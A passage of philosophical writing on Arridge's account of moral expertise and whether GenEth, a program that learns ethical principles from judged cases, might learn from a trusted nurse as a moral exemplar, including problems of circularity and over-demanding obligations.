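Arridge accepts that ethics starts from judgements but thinks philosophers rely too heavily on their own. In many other fields, experts' intuitions are more reliable than other people's, and Arridge sees no good reason for ethics to be an exception. But Arridge takes the experts in ethics to be people who understand what matters and act on it. Someone can study ethics without doing this, just as a food critic need not be able to cook, so philosophers are no more likely than anyone else to be experts.

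On this view, GenEth should perhaps learn from the nurse her colleagues most trust with difficult patients. She might also satisfy Rawls's condition that the judge not consciously apply a principle, since Arridge notes that moral exemplars describe their responses as spontaneous rather than deliberate. She may not know how to score harm from −2 to 2, but an ethicist could do that.

But someone would have to choose her, and if her colleagues do so because they like her verdicts, the program will learn her colleagues' ethics, which is the circularity Rawls wanted to avoid. Arridge thinks exemplars are easier to identify than some philosophers suggest. Colleagues could, for instance, judge her by how she treats patients when she has nothing to gain. This still takes moral judgement, but it is easier than deciding whether to challenge a muddled refusal.

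Exemplars may also be a poor guide to what other people must do. Those who make heroic sacrifices often say they had to, while most people regard such sacrifices as optional. Arridge argues that both are right, because more virtuous people have more demanding obligations. If so, a program that learned from an exceptional nurse might classify sitting up all night with a frightened patient as obligatory for an ordinary one. To prevent this, the ethicist would have to add a feature for how virtuous the user is.
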